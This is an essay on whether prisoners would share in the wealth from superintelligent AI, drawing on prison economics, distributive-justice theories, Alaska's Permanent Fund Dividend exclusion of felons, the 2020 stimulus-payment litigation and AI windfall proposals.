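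Company owners keep their companies only because the state enforces their property rights. Borretti argues that in a serious war the state would want their factories and could take them by changing names in a database. Governments today have a good reason not to do this, because people work and invest less if they expect to lose what they earn. An obedient AI would keep making missiles for its new owner, so the state would have less reason to hold back.

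Politicians and generals would be next. They need sleep and think more slowly than a machine, so a country that let AI make its military decisions would have an advantage over one that left them to people. Borretti expects human leaders to end up with ceremonial roles. He may be too confident, since a few leaders who can still switch the AI off would be enough to slow the process, but his point about shareholders doesn't depend on this.

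Even without a war, owners of capital can lose their position. European landowners entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and control of politics, but within 100 to 200 years they were minor figures. The new fortunes came from factories and railways, which landowners often failed to understand or invest in early. Suppose newcomers, including AI systems that can own things, take 1 per cent of the old owners' remaining share of the economy in each round of investment. The old owners lose half their original share after 69 rounds. If newcomers take half each time, the old owners have less than 1 per cent of their original share after seven rounds.

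In a fast-growing economy, people can lose most of their share without becoming poor, as long as their property rights survive. *On Owning Galaxies* argues against assuming that those rights will survive, calling it a failure of imagination to expect that OpenAI shares will one day buy moons and galaxies.

Whole countries could be left behind too. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* considers how nations without advanced AI of their own would have little to bargain with. Roughly 8 million of the world's 11.7 million prisoners are held outside the United States and China, where the leading AI companies are based. Their governments might want to help them but lack the means.

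If Borretti is right, a billionaire would depend on a state that gets nothing from him and that he can't force to do anything, much as a prisoner does now. So it is useful to know how states treat people in that position.

### What states spend on prisoners

The US Bureau of Prisons put the average cost of holding a federal prisoner at $44,090 in the 2023 financial year. California spends about $130,000 per prisoner, and a prison place in England and Wales costs roughly £50,000 a year.

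Prisoners earn almost nothing by comparison. *Captive Labor*, a 2022 report by the American Civil Liberties Union and the University of Chicago Law School's human rights clinic, found that average pay in American prisons was between 13 and 52 cents an hour. Seven states paid nothing for most prison jobs. At 52 cents, a prisoner who works 2,000 hours a year makes $1,040. In England and Wales, the minimum pay for a prisoner with a job is £4 a week.

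Low pay doesn't prove that prisoners' work is worth little, because they can't take a better offer. But what they produce is also worth little compared with the cost of holding them. According to the same report, American prisoners produce more than $2 billion worth of goods and services a year, and do work worth more than $9 billion in running the prisons. Divided among about 1.2 million state and federal prisoners, the total is around $9,200 each, or a fifth of the federal cost per prisoner. Most of this work is cooking, cleaning and repairs that nobody would need if the prisons were empty. The $2 billion in goods and services comes to less than $1,700 each, about 4 per cent of the federal cost.

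A state that cared only about money and power might still lock up dangerous people and train prisoners who would soon be released, so they could work and pay taxes. It would have no such reason to treat a 75-year-old with cancer who is serving life without parole, and in most American states he can't vote, either. Yet prisons do treat men like him, often late and badly, at considerable expense.

Courts have sometimes forced governments to treat prisoners better. In 2005 a federal judge found that medical care in California's prisons was so poor that one prisoner died needlessly every six or seven days. The judge took control of prison health care away from the state. In 2011 the US Supreme Court upheld an order that required California to reduce its prison population by tens of thousands. These cases are the best evidence here for Krier's view, because the prisoners had almost no money or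 political influence and still won against the government of the richest state in the country.

History also suggests that being useful doesn't protect prisoners. After the American Civil War, southern states leased convicts, most of them black, to mines, plantations and railways. By one often-quoted figure, leasing supplied 73 per cent of Alabama's state revenue in 1898. These prisoners were worth far more to the government than prisoners are today, but the companies treated them appallingly because any who died could be replaced. Workers gain from being needed when they can refuse to work or go elsewhere. Convicts could do neither, so their value only gave others a reason to exploit them.

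Drago and Laine's argument needs a small correction, because economic incentives can't fully explain how states treat people. AI threatens people by taking away their power to refuse, but prisoners lost most of that power long ago and have still kept some protection.

### Who keeps the rules for prisoners

However, much of the $44,090 is spent for other people's benefit. It pays for guards to keep prisoners confined, which voters want for their own safety. Prison staff and the towns they live in also have an interest in keeping the money coming. If AI could guard a prison for very little money, those interests would disappear, and the budget could fall sharply without anyone noticing a change in their safety. The savings could pay for excellent medical care for prisoners, but nobody would be obliged to spend them that way.

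The rules also cost little to follow while few people depend on them. At the federal rate, holding America's 1.8 million prisoners would cost about $79 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of the country's output. Supporting all 340 million Americans at the same rate would cost $15 trillion, or about half of output. A society that will pay for a small group it doesn't need might not pay for everyone. Growth would quickly shrink this problem, since the same support would take only about 5 per cent of the output of an economy ten times as large.

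A bigger weakness in the evidence is that the people who uphold prisoners' rights are voters, judges, lawyers, nurses and relatives whose work and taxes the state still needs. California obeyed the Supreme Court partly because a governor who defied it would have faced millions of people who could vote, sue, strike or leave. Nobody has yet seen how prisoners fare in a rich democracy where free citizens have lost that power too.

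Prison conditions in Congo are a grim hint of how prisoners might fare under the intelligence curse, because the government depends heavily on minerals and most free citizens have little influence over it. Makala prison in Kinshasa, built for 1,500 people, held more than 12,000 in 2024. Prisoners there died of hunger in early 2020. But Congo is also very poor and has been through decades of war, so dependence on minerals can't fully explain these conditions, and a country with a superintelligence would have no shortage of food.

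Even where free citizens have plenty of power, they don't always use it for prisoners. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's blanket ban on prisoners voting was unlawful. Six years later, MPs voted 234 to 22 to keep it, and in 2017 the government settled the dispute with minor changes that affected very few prisoners. Letting prisoners vote would have cost almost nothing, and MPs refused even though British voters were willing to pay £50,000 a year for each prisoner's cell, food and medicine.

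## The claim that advanced technology should benefit everyone

If self-interest won't make powerful people share the gains of a superintelligence with prisoners, prisoners will need a moral claim to a share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone has such a claim. Both are philosophers at Google DeepMind, but they speak for themselves, not the company.

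In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations, hiding the instrument under surgical drapes while they used it. Other doctors had nothing like it until a Flemish surgeon, Jan Palfijn, published his own version in 1723. Volvo, by contrast, let every other carmaker use its 1959 design for the three-point seat belt for free. Three-point belts have saved perhaps 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

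### What everyone is owed

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's central claim is that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, meaning technology that changes many parts of life and could do enormous good. People must actually be in a position to enjoy the goods or services, not just have an opportunity to benefit, so a free AI model does not meet this standard for a man whose prison blocks the internet. The benefit can come through a government, but only if the government passes it on.

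The claim allows unequal shares. Inventors may deserve more than other people, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reject only the idea that inventors may keep all the benefits. They conclude that in a world like ours, "something significant is owed to all". They also accept that other moral considerations could outweigh the claim in a particular case.

A murder conviction might be one of those considerations. The tests below apply Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's five arguments to prisoners, whom they never discuss, so they might not accept the results.

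### Needs and generosity

The 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to "share in scientific advancement and its benefits". Gabriel and Kasirzadeh rely on a narrower idea than the whole declaration. They argue that people have a right to basic goods such as food, shelter, education and health, and that if a technology is the best practical way to provide these, people have a claim to benefit from it.

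One objection is that the claim covers only some technologies, and another is that governments, not engineers, are responsible for human rights. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technologies which transform society tend to become necessary for a decent life, and that when governments fail, the duty passes to whoever is able to help. They concede a third objection, that the claim no longer applies once people's basic needs are met.

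Human rights cover prisoners, who need food and medicine like anyone else. Limiting those rights to what a decent life requires is also less severe than it sounds, because that standard changes over time. Nobody in 1900 had a right to antibiotics, but a prison that refused them today would be denying a basic need. If a cure stops people outside prison from dying of cancer, refusing it to prisoners will also deny a basic need. A treatment for ageing might eventually count as a basic need too, but greater mental ability probably wouldn't, so this argument supports the medical part of uplift much better than the rest.

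Beneficence, the duty to do good, has no such limit. Act consequentialists think that people must always do whatever has the best results overall. Many philosophers find that too demanding, so Gabriel and Kasirzadeh use a weaker principle, that people ought to do something extraordinarily good if it requires little sacrifice. Critics can reply that advanced AI takes a lot of money and years of effort to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that the money and effort should be judged against the size of the benefit, and that morality can sometimes demand a real sacrifice anyway.

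That dispute matters little for prisoners, because including them would add little to the cost of providing for everyone else. Beneficence would also cover benefits far beyond basic needs, and it doesn't depend on what a person has done. But it doesn't guarantee that a prisoner would benefit. While a treatment is scarce, someone trying to do the most good would start with the patients who would gain most, and a frail man of 75 might be treated late. If withholding the treatment from murderers deterred enough murders, a consequentialist would have to consider that too.

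### Birth, contribution and coercion

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child born in a rich country. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument is that this inequality is unfair and that technology should help correct it, since access to technology is a major reason some countries are richer than others. They draw on luck egalitarianism, the view that it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own.

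Someone might agree that this is unfair but prefer to send money, or deny that anyone has a duty to fix it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that rich countries are not sending enough money, that people give fairness a lot of weight in ordinary life, and that the duty may have sources other than luck.

A convicted murderer seems to fail this test, because he is in prison through his own fault. But he didn't choose where he was born, and if he grew up in a poor country, much of his disadvantage came before the crime. Prisoners awaiting trial differ from him because no court has found them at fault.

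Luck egalitarians also tend to hold people responsible only for results they could reasonably have foreseen. A man who killed someone in 1995 could foresee spending decades in prison, but he could hardly have foreseen that he would miss a cure for ageing that everyone else received while he was there. Missing the cure therefore looks like bad luck, even though his prison sentence doesn't. An opponent could answer that he knew he would lose whatever free people had. The excuse would also be much weaker for someone who killed after the cure arrived.

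The argument about knowledge starts from the fact that AI developers depend on centuries of earlier work, including the logic of Leibniz and Boole, and on people now alive who teach, mine rare minerals, run transport systems and pay taxes. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh call this shared stock the global tree of knowledge. They argue that people who draw on it should give something back, and that everyone who contributes should get something.

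The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people who merely receive a public benefit don't owe anything for it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI companies gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and make money from it, rather than passively receiving it. They also consider whether farmers, small children and people on remote islands contribute to AI. Their practical answer is that nobody could measure each person's contribution, so the best way to compensate everyone who is owed something is to make sure that everyone benefits.

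Prisoners have contributed more than most people would guess. Many work for almost no pay, and in the 1940s researchers tested malaria drugs on prisoners at Stateville in Illinois. But a man who has spent thirty years in solitary confinement has had little chance to contribute. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee, who has written about a right to be a social contributor, applies her concept of "social contribution injustice" to people convicted of crimes. If the state prevents someone from contributing, his small contribution is a poor excuse for reducing his share of the benefits.

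Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's last argument concerns the world economy, which involves cooperation on a huge scale, enforces its rules by coercion and affects people who can't opt out. Many philosophers think a state owes its citizens a fair distribution because it has this kind of power over them, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh extend the idea to the whole world. Philosophers disagree about how much global justice requires, but an economy in which 650 million people go hungry falls short of even the modest accounts. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer the objection that fixing trade rules is a job for governments, not engineers, by arguing that technology companies profit from the system and have unusual power to repair the damage.

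Few people live under more coercion than a prisoner, whose jailers decide when he eats and whether he sees a doctor. If people who use force must justify it to those they use it on, they owe him a better justification than they owe almost anyone else. His crime may justify locking him up, but withholding a medicine needs a separate justification, particularly when the state has taken away every other way of getting it. This is a better argument for prisoners than the one about trade, and it would still hold if the world economy were perfectly fair.

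### The inventor who won't sell

Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is the best-known defence of the opposite view. He thinks people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from someone entitled to it, however unequal the result, with a further rule for correcting past injustices. On this view, a company that paid for its chips and staff would own its superintelligence, and a government that taxed it to help prisoners would be violating its rights.

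Nozick accepts one limit on property rights, which he takes from John Locke. Nobody may take something unowned if that leaves others worse off than if it had stayed unowned. But the comparison is with life without private property, which would be so poor that Nozick expects owners to break the rule only in a catastrophe. In his standard example, every water hole in a desert has dried up except one, and its owner may not charge whatever he likes.

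Nozick says a medical researcher who creates an effective treatment and will sell it only on her own terms makes nobody worse off, because other people can still get the same ingredients. By this reasoning, the Chamberlens wronged nobody when they hid their forceps.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that owning a thing also puts everyone else under a duty to keep off it. It is hard to see how one person could create that duty for billions of others just by inventing something or fencing it off, especially when many of them helped to make it. Nozick saw some of the difficulty himself, asking whether an astronaut who clears a place on Mars comes to own the plot, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. *The Lockean Proviso* (2020) argues that Nozick's limit on acquisition seriously conflicts with the rest of his theory.

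AI also differs from the researcher's drug because a company that buys most of the world's advanced chips makes them scarce for everyone else. And if AI pushes wages below what people need to live on, workers who once supported themselves could starve because other people own the machines, which seems much like the case of the last water hole. Nozick's rule might therefore require some provision for free workers after the singularity. It would do less for a prisoner, who already lived on state rations and would struggle to show that AI had made him worse off.

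### People with nothing to trade

Nozick at least gives everyone rights, if not a share. The philosopher David Gauthier tried to derive morality from self-interest in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). When everyone pursues only their own advantage, they often all end up worse off than if they had accepted some limits. Gauthier argues that rational people would therefore agree on limits and stick to them.

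What someone gets from such an agreement depends on what they bring to it. Suppose the owner of some machines can produce 100 units alone, a worker can produce 10 alone, and together they can produce 130, which is 20 more than they would produce apart. In a simple case like this, Gauthier's bargaining rule splits the extra 20 equally, so the owner gets 110 and the worker gets 20. If AI can do the worker's job, the two produce only 110 together, the same as they would apart. The worker then gets 10, and a prisoner who can produce nothing alone gets nothing.

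Gauthier accepts that animals and people with severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality of this kind. Prisoners with nothing to trade would apparently fall outside it too. He does say that people may not bring to a bargain an advantage they gained by making the other side worse off. That rule could help a prisoner whose weak position comes from being locked up, but it protects only people with whom the other side wants to cooperate.

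This could turn out to be right as a prediction of how powerful people will behave, but it is much less convincing as an account of what they owe others. If a superintelligence no longer needed its owners, they too would fall outside morality and would have no grounds for complaint if it took their property. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who thinks that anyone who isn't simply an egoist will recognise some minimal concern for people facing starvation or early death from preventable disease. Gauthier wanted to persuade egoists as well, which he could do only by leaving out the people they have no use for.

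In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer selfish people a better reason to share, which is that nobody knows yet who will win. For example, ten equally large countries might each have the same chance of building superintelligence first. The winner's people will get $1 million a year each, and everyone else will stay at $10,000. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, this gamble is worth only as much to each person as a guaranteed income of about $15,850. If the countries agreed beforehand to share the gains equally, everyone would get $109,000.

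This gives a country a good reason to insure itself, but a weaker reason to include prisoners. Most people negotiating such a deal would already know they were not serving life sentences. They might include prisoners in case they or their children ended up in prison, but people who negotiate treaties rarely have much reason to fear that.

### Whose fault it is

Luck egalitarians think what society owes people depends on whether they are to blame for being worse off, not on whether they are useful. Ronald Dworkin, one of the most influential of them, separates brute luck, which people couldn't choose or foresee, from option luck, the result of a gamble they knowingly took. In his view, society should make up for bad brute luck, but it doesn't have to make up for bad option luck if people had a fair chance to insure themselves.

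In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Anderson (1999) objects that luck egalitarianism abandons people to the results of their choices. She imagines an uninsured driver who makes an illegal turn and is badly hurt in the crash. On the strictest version of the view, which she attributes to Eric Rakowski, an ambulance crew could justly leave him to die by the road. If they took him to hospital and a hearing found him at fault, he would have no claim to stay on the respirator. The view would also treat soldiers who volunteered, people who built houses near a geological fault, and women who gave up wages to look after children as having chosen their risks.

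Anderson also objects to how luck egalitarians help people. She imagines a State Equality Board sending out cheques with letters explaining that the recipients are stupid, untalented or ugly. She calls this pity and contrasts it with compassion, which responds to suffering without judging the sufferer. The Red Cross, for example, helps all the victims of a war, including the aggressors.

Anderson's own theory, democratic equality, guarantees everyone the means to live as an equal citizen, however foolishly they behave. Her only exception is for convicted criminals, who may lose basic liberties and equal standing in society but, as human beings, are still entitled to adequate food, shelter and medical care. A prisoner is therefore entitled to roughly the same things as under the human rights argument, while the reckless driver keeps the full guarantee.

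In *Outlaws*, Anderson (2014) doesn't accept that a conviction excuses every kind of exclusion. She describes mass incarceration as one of the ways modern states withhold the ordinary protections and benefits of the law from whole groups of people, and she calls the practice fundamentally anti-democratic.

Knight (2005), in *In Defence of Luck Egalitarianism*, replies that nobody Anderson names wants to abandon careless people. Dworkin supports a public health scheme, and even Rakowski says there may be good reasons for not letting people go without any insurance. Knight himself argues that a humane society will treat careless people when they get hurt, so it should tax everyone in advance to stop the careless from living at the expense of the careful. He says luck egalitarianism "gives way to urgent need" in these cases.

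This shows that luck egalitarians don't want to leave drivers by the roadside. But Knight gets the driver help by adding a principle of need to the theory, which is much of what Anderson was asking for. He would also let the government bill careless patients who can afford to pay, and he doesn't think it has to treat careless and careful people equally when both need help. Under this scheme, a prisoner could expect treatment after a heart attack. He might still be last in line for a treatment for ageing, because the people waiting for it, though all slowly dying, would not look like emergencies.

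Arneson (1999), another of the philosophers Anderson criticised, makes a distinction that is more favourable to prisoners. It may be bad for people to be worse off through no fault of their own, but it doesn't follow that people at fault ought to be worse off. That conclusion also requires believing that everyone should be exactly as well off as they deserve. Luck egalitarianism may leave a murderer without a claim to an equal share, but it gives nobody a reason to keep that share from him. Whether he should forfeit it as a punishment depends on what punishment is for, which a theory of fair shares can't settle.

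### Equality, enough, or the worst off first

Arneson doesn't think equality matters in itself. He thinks a benefit is worth more when it goes to someone whose life is going badly, a view called prioritarianism. He would also give somewhat less weight to people who are responsible for their own bad situation. If *g* is the gain to a person, *w* is how well their life is going and *r* is how far they are to blame for it, his view comes to something like

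value = *g* × *p*(*w*) × *q*(*r*),

where *p* gets smaller as the person's life gets better and *q* gets smaller as they become more to blame. Arneson doesn't say how large these weights should be, and the choice makes an enormous difference. Suppose that the value of an income is its square root, and that a prisoner's counts for a fraction *q* of anyone else's. The best division then gives each prisoner *q*² times as much as everybody else. If other people get $100,000 and a prisoner's claim counts for half, he gets $25,000. If his claim counts for a tenth, he gets $1,000. He gets something so long as his claim counts at all, but he may not get enough.

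Arneson's main example is a mountain rescue team that can carry out only one of three equally dangerous missions. It can save schoolchildren caught in an unexpected blizzard, experienced climbers who knowingly took a hard route, or drunken tourists who ignored the rangers' warnings. Most people would choose the children, but few would refuse to rescue the tourists if there were enough teams for everyone. Having a drug that costs almost nothing to copy is more like having enough teams, so giving lower priority to people who are to blame for their situation would matter mainly in the early years, while supplies were short.

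Sufficientarians think what matters is that everyone has enough. Anderson is close to this view, because income inequality doesn't trouble her much once all citizens can live as equals. Arneson objects that, on this view, it makes no difference to justice whether someone is just above the threshold for having enough or far above it. He also thinks an absolute guarantee is too strict, because some people can't be brought up to the threshold at any cost, and others only at an enormous cost. The second problem is real in prison hospitals today, but it should shrink as treatments get better and cheaper.

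*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) proposes that economists measure value with critical thresholds of this kind, so that gains elsewhere can't make up for a shortfall. Thresholds would reveal exclusions that an average hides. Leaving out every prisoner on Earth would barely change the average gain, but it would leave all of them below the threshold.

A prisoner would get the most from a strictly equal division. Guaranteeing everyone enough is probably a safer hope, because officials can do it without first deciding how much blame he deserves. But this works only if his threshold is the same as everyone else's, and Anderson's version sets a lower one for criminals.

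### Sharing the risk

People who build a superintelligence may kill everyone, including people who had no say. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She shares the danger, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. They suggest a general rule, the Risk Compensation Principle, under which people exposed to a risk by others would be compensated for the risk itself, since nobody could compensate the girl after a disaster that killed her. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention this argument in favour of their claim but don't develop it.

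This may be the best argument a prisoner has. He faces the same danger as the girl and had no more say in it. His crime makes no difference, just as a driver who nearly runs over a convict wrongs him as much as he would wrong anyone else. It also doesn't matter whether he is useful, has contributed anything or is liked. Even people who reject redistribution should take the argument seriously, because he is asking for compensation for a danger that other people imposed on him.

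However, the compensation might be fairly small. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI kills a man who would otherwise live another 40 years. On average, he loses four years. He can be compensated only if he survives, which has a 90 per cent chance, so he is owed 4 ÷ 0.9, or about 4.4 extra years of life or something equally valuable. A prisoner with ten years left would be owed about 1.1 years. This is much better than nothing, but far less than the centuries of life that a cure for ageing could add.

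### What a tiny share could buy

Bostrom and colleagues also point out that a very rich society could satisfy many values almost completely with a tiny part of its wealth. They imagine an economy in which 5 per cent of output would give every human $40,000 a year and futuristic health care. World output would have to reach about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 level but only about six doublings. In that economy, paying each of the world's 11.7 million prisoners $40,000 a year would take less than 0.01 per cent of output.

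In such a world, they argue, whether people are generous at all matters more than how generous they are. If 0.1 per cent of a state's output could give everyone on Earth an excellent life, raising the amount given from nothing to 0.1 per cent would matter far more than raising it from 0.1 to 10 per cent. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a very small quantity. Their argument resembles Paul Christiano's argument that an AI might spare humanity if it cared about people even slightly.

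But Bostrom and colleagues apply this only to values that meet little objection apart from their cost, and people object to helping prisoners for other reasons. Let *ε* be how much a society values prisoners living well, *c* the value it places on whatever else it could do with the money, and *δ* the strength of its wish that prisoners should not live well. It will include them if

*ε* > *c* + *δ*.

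Growth can reduce *c* to almost zero, but it doesn't change *δ*. Bostrom and colleagues describe a planner who cares mostly about people who want to eat meat and only slightly about animals. Once the economy is rich enough, she will act against factory farming, and if meat substitutes are good enough, the meat-eaters lose nothing. But no substitute would satisfy someone who objects to a murderer having a good life.

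## Payments meant for everyone, and who is excluded

People who agree that everyone deserves a share still have to write a rule for paying it. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly share of its oil money since 1982, and people who want to share the wealth from AI often cite this program as a model. They seldom mention that in 1988 Alaska stopped paying people in prison for felonies.

### Alaska's oil dividend

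Alaska must put at least a quarter of its mineral income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which holds more than $89 billion. The state pays residents part of the fund's investment earnings each year.

Alaska's first dividend plan gave every adult one unit for each year they had lived there since statehood in 1959. Two people who had arrived in 1978 sued, and the US Supreme Court struck the plan down in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982). Alaska switched to equal payments and included children, whose parents claim for them. Non-citizens can qualify if they are permanent residents or refugees. *The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend and Membership in the State's Political Community* (Griffin, 2012) describes three main kinds of lawsuit over eligibility, brought by newcomers, non-citizens and imprisoned felons.

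Prisoners could claim Alaska's dividend at first. The Alaska Legislature (1984) considered a bill to exclude felons, even while they were on probation or parole. The law it passed four years later, *An Act Relating to permanent fund dividends for individuals incarcerated* (1988), was narrower. It denied felons the year's dividend if they had spent any part of the twelve months to 30 June in prison for the crime. Legislators told officials to keep counting these prisoners when calculating each payment, so nobody else's cheque grew. They wanted the withheld money to go to a fund for crime victims.

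*An Act Relating to permanent fund dividend program notice requirements* (1996) extended the bar to anyone sentenced for a felony during the year, even if they weren't sent to prison, and to people jailed for a lesser crime who had at least two earlier convictions. It also gave a new reason for the bar, to recover some of the cost of prison and probation. Every dividend payment had to come with a note explaining who was excluded and why.

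Prisoners challenged the 1988 law and won in a lower court. The Alaska Supreme Court reversed that decision in *State v. Anthony* (1991), finding that the bar didn't violate the right to equal protection. It then agreed to hear a second argument, that the state was adding to the punishment for crimes people had committed before the law existed. It rejected this too, because it didn't regard losing the dividend as a punishment. One of the prisoners, Sidney Hertz, tried again over his 1993 dividend and lost in *Hertz v. Storer*.

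That ruling makes it harder to defend the bar as something criminals deserve. A judge is supposed to fit a punishment to the crime, but nobody fits the loss of the dividend to the crime, so a burglar and a murderer who each spend ten years in prison lose the same ten payments.

The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023 and $1,702 in 2024. It fell to $1,000 in 2025, when more than 600,000 people qualified, according to *Department of Revenue Announces 2025 Permanent Fund Dividend Amount* (2025). The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists the latest payment as $1,200, including $200 towards energy costs. Someone in prison throughout this period missed out on $8,498 in dividends. Earning that much at 52 cents an hour, the upper end of average pay for American prison jobs, would take about eight years of full-time work.

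Since 16 September 2026, Alaska has let people whose convictions a court overturned claim the dividends they missed. The legislature passed this change by 58 votes to 2, according to *Wrongfully convicted Alaskans can now apply for withheld PFDs under new law* (KYUK, 2026). A national registry lists only nine known wrongful convictions in Alaska, which led to a combined 76 years in prison. Senator Scott Kawasaki, who sponsored the bill, called the missing dividends "a loss of personal property". If they are property, taking them from guilty people looks much like a fine. The state can answer that guilty prisoners were never eligible and so never owned the money, but by that reasoning the legislature could take the dividend from anyone by changing who is eligible.

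### Where the prisoners' money goes

A murdered man's family surely has a better claim to his killer's dividend than the killer does. If victims received all the withheld money, that would be the best argument for withholding it.

Victims receive very little of the money. Since 2018 the state has moved it into a restorative justice account, and the statute, as FindLaw reproduces it, sets aside only 10 to 13 per cent for the victims' compensation fund. The prison department gets 79 to 88 per cent, and about 2 per cent pays for grants to victims' services and programmes against domestic and sexual violence, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Rape and domestic violence victims are getting shortchanged in Alaska budget* (2024). State representative Julie Coulombe proposed reversing the shares so that victims' services got most of the money, which she put at $6 million to $7 million a year.

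The prison department therefore gains from the exclusion and would need other funding if the legislature ended it. Alaska could end the exclusion and still help victims by deducting any court-ordered restitution from prisoners' payments and letting them keep the rest.

The $1,200 dividend covers only about ten days of prison at the federal average cost of $44,090 a year. But the argument for reimbursement becomes more dangerous to prisoners as payments grow. If everyone received $40,000 a year from AI wealth, a state could take a prisoner's entire share and truthfully say it was recovering its costs.

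The bar also affects prisoners' families and communities unevenly. Alaska Native people are less than 20 per cent of the state's population but were 40 per cent of its prisoners in 2025, so their families and villages bear far more than their share of the loss.

### The relief payments of 2020

Early in the Covid pandemic, the CARES Act, which became law on 27 March 2020, offered Americans $1,200 for each eligible person and $500 more for each qualifying child. Its definition of an eligible person didn't mention prisoners. It covered "any individual" except nonresident aliens, other people's dependants, estates and trusts.

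On 10 April the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority, issued 81.4 million payments. According to the court's order in *Scholl v. Mnuchin* (2020), 84,861 of them, worth about $100 million in total, went to people in prison. Those recipients were about 4 per cent of the roughly two million people then in American prisons and jails.

The Treasury's auditors raised concerns about the payments to prisoners. IRS managers replied that the Act didn't prohibit these payments, but then decided that neither prisoners nor dead people were entitled to them. The IRS removed prisoners from the payments it made on 1 and 8 May. On 6 May it announced on its website that prisoners didn't qualify and should return any money they had received. It also had state prison departments intercept payments, according to news reports cited in the lawsuit.

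The IRS defined who counted as imprisoned by citing a section of the Social Security Act that suspends benefits for people in prison. Congress had written that exclusion for a different programme and had not voted to apply it to this one.

Colin Scholl and Lisa Strawn sued on 1 August on behalf of everyone the IRS had refused to pay because they were imprisoned. The government argued that they hadn't lost anything yet, because they could ask for the money on their next tax return and sue if the IRS refused. Judge Phyllis Hamilton disagreed, finding that being denied the payment in 2020 was a harm. She issued a temporary order on 24 September and a permanent one on 14 October.

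The Congressional Research Service's *Scholl v. Mnuchin and Economic Impact Payments* (2021) explains Hamilton's reasoning. Congress had listed the exceptions, and the Treasury had no power to add another. Congress had excluded prisoners in a 2008 version of the same section of the tax code, so it knew how to do that. The IRS had also taken three positions. It first paid prisoners, then refused to, and during the lawsuit said it would pay people who had been in prison for only part of the year. Its lawyers claimed that the policy was meant to prevent fraud, but the IRS hadn't given that reason when it adopted the policy. The Equal Justice Society's *Federal Court Confirms IRS Unlawfully Withheld Stimulus Relief From Incarcerated People* (2020) quotes Hamilton's conclusion that prisoners were "not excludable".

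Her order stopped the IRS from refusing people the $1,200 solely because they were in prison, but it did not itself pay anyone. The September order gave the agency 30 days to reconsider those it had already refused. People with too little income to file a tax return still had to apply. They could do so online until 21 November, but most prisoners couldn't use that option. Paper forms had to be posted by 30 October, an extended deadline that fell 16 days after the final ruling. Anyone who missed the deadline had to claim the money on a tax return the following year.

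The IRS went back to processing prisoners' claims. Congress approved a second payment of $600 in December 2020 and a third of $1,400 in March 2021, and did not exclude prisoners from either. By then legislators knew that the wording included prisoners. In March the Senate voted 50 to 49 against an amendment to keep the third payment from prisoners, so one changed vote might have denied them that $1,400. A prisoner who qualified for all three payments could receive $3,200.

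### What an AI company might owe

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to fund an AI dividend, in which AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if those profits become extremely large. The promise costs little while success looks unlikely. For a firm with a 1 per cent chance of enormous profits by 2060, the paper estimates the expected cost in today's terms at about $649 million, roughly 60 per cent more than the most generous American company gave in cash in 2015.

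The proposed payments work like income tax, with a higher rate on each further slice of profit:

| Slice of profit, as a share of world output | Share of that slice owed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose that a firm's profits equal 2 per cent of world output. It owes nothing on the first 0.1 per cent, 1 per cent of the next 0.9 and 20 per cent of the last 1:

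(0.01 × 0.9%) + (0.20 × 1%) = 0.009% + 0.2% = 0.209% of world output.

World output is about $120 trillion a year, so the firm would make $2.4 trillion in profit and owe about a tenth of that, or about $251 billion. Split equally among 8.2 billion people, that comes to about $31 each.

The clause raises much less if several companies share the profits. Five firms that each earned 0.4 per cent of world output would together make the same $2.4 trillion, but each would owe only 0.003 per cent of world output, for a total of $18 billion, or about $2.20 per person. A company could therefore owe much less by splitting itself up, unless the contract prevented it.

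The clause would pay for a good life only if one firm took over much of a far larger economy. If world output grew tenfold and one firm's profits made up half of it, the firm would owe nearly 22 per cent of world output, or about $32,000 per person. A firm that rich would also be very hard to hold to its promise.

O'Keefe and colleagues describe these brackets as preliminary and don't specify who would get the money, saying only that it should benefit humanity broadly. It might pay for job retraining rather than go out in equal cheques. They want whoever distributes it to be effective and accountable, to keep AI developers willing to sign, and to spend the money in a way people feel is fair. If the public thought it unfair to pay murderers, it could use the fairness condition to exclude prisoners.

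### Who would get an AI dividend

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund that would tax large companies and privately owned land at 2.5 per cent of their value every year. He valued American companies at $50 trillion and land at $30 trillion, assumed that both would double in a decade, and subtracted 15 per cent for the effect of the tax. That leaves $136 trillion, on which the tax would raise $3.4 trillion a year, or about $13,500 for each of 250 million adults.

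Altman would pay "all citizens over 18", which leaves out children and non-citizens. Under that wording, a prisoner who is a citizen would qualify. But a state could take the whole $13,500 payment to recover the cost of imprisoning him, which is several times higher.

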